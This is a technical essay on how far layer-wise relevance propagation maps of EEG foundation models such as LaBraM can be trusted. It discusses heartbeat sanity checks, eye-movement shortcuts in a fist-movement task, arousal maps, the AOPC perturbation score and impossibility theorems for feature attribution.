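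| Natural heartbeats, with Iz blanked or shifted | Change in the trained detector's output | Fairly high | High in training, lower in the test |
| Artificial heartbeats across the scalp | Labels match only the added signal | High for the source, low for the electrode | Fairly high |
| Artificial heartbeats at one electrode | No other electrode is informative | Very high | Moderate |
| Objects or tags in images | Removing or adding the cue | High | Low for EEG |
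| Weights set by hand | The weights themselves | Complete | Very low |

Simulated EEG falls between the artificial heartbeats and the images. The most recent image tests, such as Domeniconi and colleagues' shapes on picture-book backgrounds, still rely on an argument from the data that the network must use the cue. Some of these shapes are very small, which makes the task harder for methods that produce coarse maps.

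Shifting the trace at Iz would be the most useful addition to the published heartbeat test, because it uses the existing detectors and recordings. But if most unfaithful methods also highlighted Iz, a pass would still be weak evidence for LRP, even if the shift raised *m* nearly to 1. Controls with untrained networks and faulty methods are therefore still needed when the model's strategy is known.

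The test with artificial heartbeats at one electrode would be a good one to run first. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, but that passing doesn't guarantee the method works on real data. If LRP could not find a heartbeat present at only one electrode, there would be little reason to trust its map of a signal that reaches most of the scalp.

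## Does a pass on heartbeats justify trusting the maps on other tasks?

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues treat the heartbeat result as support for their maps of movement and emotion, which come from the same method and the same kind of model. Even if LRP's result for Iz is correct, trusting the other maps needs a separate argument, because a method can find one strong signal and still misplace several weak ones.

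### The case for some transfer

All the maps come from LaBraM, with the same LRP rules, average reference and sampling rate, so many serious mistakes would affect every task. For example, the software might have listed the electrodes in the wrong order, so that the relevance of Iz appeared at Cz, or the rules for attention might have spread relevance over the whole scalp. Either mistake would have made a single bright electrode in the expected place unlikely.

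An invented calculation shows how much a pass should increase trust in the arousal map. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a gross error that would put the heartbeat map's peak at a random one of 60 electrodes, and that without such an error the peak falls on Iz with probability 0.3. A pass, meaning a peak on Iz, lowers the chance of a gross error to about 1.4 per cent. If the arousal map has a 50 per cent chance of being right when there is no gross error, the pass raises its overall chance of being right from 40 to 49 per cent. No heartbeat result could raise that chance above 50 per cent, because the test gives no evidence about subtler errors.

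The benefit is greatest for arousal and valence, which use the same recordings and electrodes as the heartbeat test. The movement data come from a public dataset with its own list of 64 electrodes and a different frequency filter, so a mistake in the electrode order there would not have affected the heartbeat map.

### What changes between the tasks

| | Heartbeats | Left or right fist | Arousal and valence |
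|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cue | One sharp deflection, strongest low on the head | A rhythm that weakens on one side of the head | Several candidates, none certain |
| Outputs per four-second window | 800 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean balanced accuracy after fine-tuning | 75.0% | 62.5% | 54.6% and 55.2% |
| Standard deviation between runs, in points | 0.3 | 10.7 | 1.2 and 0.7 |
| Known answer | Source known, electrode likely | Brain region expected | None |

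The difference in accuracy affects what a map describes. A model that identified the correct class in a share *k* of cases and chose at random between two classes in the rest would have an accuracy of *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. An accuracy of 75 per cent corresponds to a *k* of 50 per cent, and 55 per cent to a *k* of 10 per cent. On this simple picture, nine in ten of the arousal decisions depend on signals unrelated to arousal, and the summed map combines them with the other decisions. A faithful map would still describe what influenced the output, but it could be a poor guide to arousal.

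Other tasks also involve different kinds of cues. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* tested 63 standard EEG features on LaBraM and two other models. For each feature, the researchers removed the matching information from the model's internal activations and checked whether performance fell by more than after a random removal of similar size. The models most consistently used features of the frequency spectrum, such as the strength of a rhythm. A simple classifier built on the confirmed features recovered about 99 per cent of the models' advantage over random features for detecting depression, but only 56 per cent for detecting stress. For tasks like detecting stress, models may therefore use signals that nobody has described, so an expert would have no expectation to compare the map with.

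LRP has a particular problem when the cue is a weakening rhythm. Imagining a hand movement weakens certain rhythms over the opposite side of the brain. Suppose a model outputs *a*² − *b*², where *a* and *b* are the amplitudes of a rhythm at C3, on the left, and C4, on the right. At rest both are 2 and the output is 0. When the person imagines moving the left hand, *b* falls to 1 and the output rises to 3. LRP would give C3 a score of 4 and C4 a score of −1, although only C4 changed. If *b* fell to 0, C4 would get a score of 0.

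These scores are correct relative to a flat recording, but a neuroscientist could easily look for the effect on the wrong side of the head. The heartbeat test can't expose this problem, because a heartbeat adds voltage where the model should find it.

### Left and right fists

In the movement task, people closed one fist, or imagined closing it, when a target appeared on that side of a screen. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained LaBraM in three ways, five times each: fine-tuning all the weights, training only a new output network, and training everything from random weights. Only two fine-tuned runs scored above 70 per cent on new people, and most of the others scored close to chance.

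The maps fell into two groups. Relevance was concentrated around the eyes in the runs that failed, but lay further back in the successful ones, at the temples and the sides of the forehead, and more on one side of the head. Across the 15 runs, eleven electrodes had significantly more relevance than the rest, seven of them near the eyes. FT7's share of relevance, by the left temple, rose with accuracy on new people (rank correlation 0.825).

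Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious movements. They suggest that people looked towards the target and that the failed models learned to use these eye movements.

This explains why a model might use eye movements, but not why it should then fail. If new people also look towards the target, a model that relies on eye movements should do well on them too. Results on the same public dataset suggest that such signals generalise. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) trained several EEG foundation models on the dataset's four-way version of the imagined-movement task and tested them on new people. Setting the central electrodes to zero lowered LaBraM's balanced accuracy by 2.4 points, while doing the same to the electrodes at the very front and back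 lowered it by 8.3. All six models compared, including a small conventional network, lost more accuracy from the second change. Širca and colleagues blame eye movements and leave the dataset out of their attribution analyses, though responses to the target in the visual cortex, at the back of the head, could also contribute.

The failed runs may therefore have a different explanation. Their training error converged, so they had probably memorised their training examples. Blinks and eye movements produce some of the largest voltages in EEG, and LRP scores tend to grow with voltage, so the eyes might stand out in a model's map even if the model had learned nothing that generalises. The heartbeat result doesn't show which explanation is right. It would help to blank the eye electrodes in the failed models' input and measure the effect on their *training* accuracy.

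The evidence is better for the successful runs, because Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues tested a prediction from the map. They picked five electrodes on the left side of the head (T9, T7, FT7, FC5 and C5), near the part of the motor cortex that controls the face, and the matching five on the right. They then trained 20 new models with all the electrodes, 20 with only these ten and 20 without them.

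| Electrodes available | Mean balanced accuracy (SD) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.664 (0.116) |
| Only the ten | 0.635 (0.120) |
| All except the ten | 0.584 (0.099) |

The difference between the first and last rows was significant (*p* = .028). The medians (0.736 and 0.530) were further apart than the means because runs tended either to succeed or to stay near chance. Removing the ten electrodes seems mainly to have made runs succeed less often.

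The ten electrodes alone kept about 82 per cent of the advantage over guessing, and the other electrodes alone kept 51 per cent, so the two groups carry overlapping information. The researchers didn't test removing ten *other* electrodes, so some of the fall might come simply from having fewer electrodes. Because the models were new, the result also doesn't show that the two mapped models relied on these ten.

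The experiment also doesn't show what signal the models detected, even if LRP found the right electrodes. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues think that even the successful models may use brain activity related to eye movements instead of hand movements. But electrodes at the temples also pick up activity from the jaw muscles and the electric field of the eyes themselves.

### Arousal and valence

For arousal, the maps repeatedly showed strong relevance at P6, an electrode towards the back of the head on the right, where earlier studies had also found a link with arousal. Relevance had the opposite sign in a central cluster of C2, Cz, FC2 and CP2, above the cortex involved in movement and bodily sensation. This pattern appeared in all three kinds of training. The later statistical test confirmed that the relevance at these electrodes was unusually large, but it ignored signs, so the evidence for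 opposite signs at P6 and the centre comes only from looking at the maps.

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues suggest two explanations for the central cluster. The model may have detected the brain activity that accompanies thumb movements, since people rated their feelings by moving a thumb on a touchpad, or it may have detected a state of motor readiness caused by high arousal. They lean towards an explanation specific to arousal, because people rated valence with the same thumb and the valence maps lack the central cluster. Those maps highlighted T7 and TP7 on the left and, less consistently, four electrodes at the back.

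The comparison with valence doesn't rule out thumb movement as an explanation, because the two ratings may have involved different movements or movements at different times. If people adjusted the arousal rating mostly during exciting scenes, thumb movement would predict high arousal without predicting valence. Researchers could settle this by using the touchpad data to compare the maps and the model's accuracy between periods when the thumb was moving and periods when it was still.

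Both readings also assume that the map is right about the cluster, and the heartbeat test gives little support for that. The heartbeat map had a single bright electrode, Iz. In the arousal maps, the median share of the highest-scoring electrode, C2, was 4.3 per cent, compared with about 1.4 per cent for a typical electrode. The 15 significant electrodes together held roughly 45 per cent. A method could easily be accurate enough to find Iz and still be too noisy to distinguish a 4 per cent share from a 1 per cent share.

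Consistency between runs makes random noise a less likely explanation, but a systematic bias would be just as consistent. The models also did no better than a conventional linear method, which scored 55.5 per cent on arousal and 55.7 per cent on valence. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues treat the central cluster as a hypothesis for future research, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### A score based on removing electrodes

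The blanking test on the movement task doesn't need a known answer. Its score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), measures how quickly the output changes as the most relevant electrodes go. If *f*(*x*) is the original output and *x*⁽ˢ⁾ is the recording after *s* electrodes have gone, the usual formula for *L* steps is

AOPC = [1 / (*L* + 1)] ⟨Σₛ (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁽ˢ⁾))⟩

The sum runs from 1 to *L*, and the angle brackets stand for the average over test windows. A high score means the top-ranked electrodes mattered to the output.

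The formula suits models in which the chosen class has its own score, which falls as evidence for it disappears. LaBraM's movement model has a single output, positive for one fist and negative for the other, so removing the evidence for a negative decision makes the output *rise*. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues therefore multiply each window's sum by the sign of its original output:

AOPC = [1 / (*L* + 1)] ⟨sign(*f*(*x*)) Σₛ (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁽ˢ⁾))⟩

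Suppose three steps take one output from 2 to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and another from −2 to −1.5, −1 and −0.5. The sums are 3 and −3. Without the extra sign they would cancel, but with it both windows score 3/4 = 0.75. The ranking for each decision gets the same correction, so the electrodes that most support the decision come first.

Gradient × input is a fairer baseline for LRP than a random order, which removes evidence for and against the decision alike, so the effects largely cancel. LRP scored 0.804, which is 2.4 times the 0.340 of gradient × input and more than 15 times the 0.052 of a random order.

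The advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of LRP's mean over the 596 windows would be only about 0.035 if the windows were independent. But the effect varied greatly between windows, with a standard deviation of 0.860. The test also covered only the best movement model, which was about 75 per cent accurate, and no emotion model. A ranking might work much less well for a model that is barely better than guessing.

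Blanking an electrode also gives the model a flat signal, which can itself lower accuracy. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues replaced each electrode's signal with the mean across all channels, which is close to a flat line in average-referenced data. Širca and colleagues measured how such inputs affect LaBraM by dropping each electrode with a probability of one half. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 points over eight datasets when they set the dropped electrodes to zero, but by only 2.0 when they left them out of the input, which LaBraM allows. Most of the 7.7-point drop therefore came from the flat signals rather than the missing information.

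The AOPC test used the same kind of blanking for every ranking, so the blanking alone doesn't explain why LRP came first. But the scores may partly reflect which electrodes disturb the model most when their signals go flat. Repeating the test with the electrodes left out would show how much of LRP's lead remains.

### The same method on other models

If success on one task were good evidence for success on others, a method should perform fairly consistently across models and recordings. *EEG-Xplain* tested this for six methods, not including LRP, on five EEG foundation models. The test masks one channel at a time, records how far the model's output drops, and computes the rank correlation between these drops and the method's scores. A correlation of 1 means that the method ranked the channels in the same order as the drops.

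The results below come from classifying hospital recordings as normal or abnormal. Occlusion scores an input by masking it. Integrated gradients is mathematically closer to LRP than occlusion is.

| Model | Occlusion, normal | Occlusion, abnormal | Integrated gradients, normal | Integrated gradients, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGMamba | 0.991 | 0.900 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| CBraMod | 0.594 | 0.991 | 0.712 | 0.979 |
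| LaBraM | 0.720 | 0.627 | −0.146 | 0.551 |
| EEGPT | 0.717 | 0.670 | 0.058 | 0.490 |
| BIOT | −0.412 | 0.762 | −0.350 | 0.094 |

For occlusion on normal recordings, the correlation ranged from nearly perfect for EEGMamba to −0.412 for BIOT. The LaBraM row is even more relevant, because the correlation for integrated gradients went from −0.146 to 0.551 when only the class changed.

The table probably overstates how much the methods vary. Its caption names a single recording for each class, so chance may play a large part. Occlusion should do well almost automatically, since the check is itself a form of masking. So a negative correlation suggests that the result depends on details such as what replaces the masked signal, or whether the experimenter masks a whole channel at once or piece by piece. *EEG-Xplain* also suggests that the low scores of LaBraM and BIOT reflect how well the models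 had learned the task. That explanation doesn't make the emotion maps more trustworthy, because they come from models that had learned little.

Širca and colleagues tried the same attention-aware version of LRP on several foundation models, and it failed on two. One was NeuroRVQ, which builds on LaBraM's design. Its first layers produce values of around 0.01, and LRP divides by these values, so relevance grew about a hundredfold in each of the 12 Transformer blocks and the pattern over the scalp was destroyed. The other, BrainOmni, converts its signals into codes from a fixed list, and relevance can't pass through that step properly. Širca and colleagues used gradient × input for both models instead.

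A pass on one architecture therefore does not guarantee a pass on another, even a closely related one. However, a failure of this kind would have ruined LaBraM's heartbeat map. LRP was stable on LaBraM and three other models, and gradient × input gave similar patterns on them, so LaBraM appears to be one of the models that LRP suits.

Širca and colleagues' maps for LaBraM look reasonable and agree with some of the direct tests. On a task with real movements, relevance was concentrated at the central electrodes. Setting those to zero lowered performance by 32.3 points, compared with 5.5 for electrodes at the front and back. On a Korean imagined-movement dataset, the map had a central peak but also some relevance at the forehead, and zeroing each of the two electrode groups lowered performance by almost the same amount, 4.4 and 4.5 points. A reader who looked only at the expected peak would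 have missed the contribution of the front and back electrodes. Širca and colleagues therefore treat a plausible map as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model.

### A theorem that seems to rule out transfer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on a large class of attribution methods, those that are both complete and linear. For these methods, no rule for reading the scores can reliably predict how a model responds to changes in an input better than guessing would.

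- A method is **complete** if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, such as a flat recording.
- A method is **linear** if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about. Its other assumption is that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this second assumption.

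Three hypothetical models each take the voltage at one electrode as input. All three output 0 for a flat recording and 1 when the voltage is 1. Model A's output rises steadily between those points. Model B's output rises to 2 at a voltage of 0.5 and then falls to 1. Model C's output reaches 1 at a voltage of 0.5 and stays there.

| Model | Effect of a slightly higher voltage | Fall in output after blanking | Score from a complete method | LRP score |
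|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Output rises | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Output falls | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| C | No change | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A complete method with a flat baseline must give the electrode a score of 1 every time, so one can't tell from the score whether a higher voltage would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The epsilon rule gives the LRP scores if the models consist of units that replace negative sums with zero. For example, B is the output of one such unit with input 4*x* minus the output of another with input 6*x* − 3.

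Bilodeau and colleagues don't name LRP in their main argument, and their definitions suggest that the theorem doesn't cover it. Biases absorb some relevance, so the scores on the map don't add up as completeness requires. Removing the biases from a simple network of this kind restores completeness, but the set of models is then too limited for the theorem. With one input and no biases, the network's output is a straight line on each side of zero, so it could not behave like B or C. The version of LRP for Transformers also loses relevance at the softmax by design.

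The gamma rule breaks linearity too. In the earlier example, two inputs contribute 10 and −9 to one unit. A complete and linear method with a flat baseline would give them those scores, but the gamma rule shrinks both.

The theorem doesn't apply to LRP, but that doesn't make LRP reliable. In the table, its scores separate the three models by their response to a small change, but they give the wrong effect of blanking for B and C. Model C is worrying for EEG because its output depends entirely on the electrode, yet the electrode gets no relevance. This happens because the response has levelled off and the biases receive the whole score. An electrode with a strong, clear signal could disappear from a map for the same reason.

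The theorem also concerns the worst case, showing that misleading models exist, but ordinary training might rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in nearly every case. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The study did not test LRP.

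A different theorem might apply more directly to EEG. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when the inputs are collinear, meaning that some can be calculated from others. Average-referenced electrodes are collinear when a model receives all of them. Equally good models can then rely on different electrodes, so no single ranking can be right about all of those models.

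Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model, then running the model many times on altered inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90 per cent of cases in which a model responds to small changes in any of ten inputs, with no false alarms. This assumes that the model's output can't change too abruptly.

To test whether the arousal models' output depends on the central cluster, an experimenter could leave C2, Cz, FC2 and CP2 out of the input and compare the effect with that of leaving out other groups of four neighbouring electrodes. Accuracy would be a poor measure of the effect, since it can fall by only about five points before it reaches chance. The change in the model's output for each window would be far more sensitive, and measuring it requires no knowledge of what arousal looks like in the brain.
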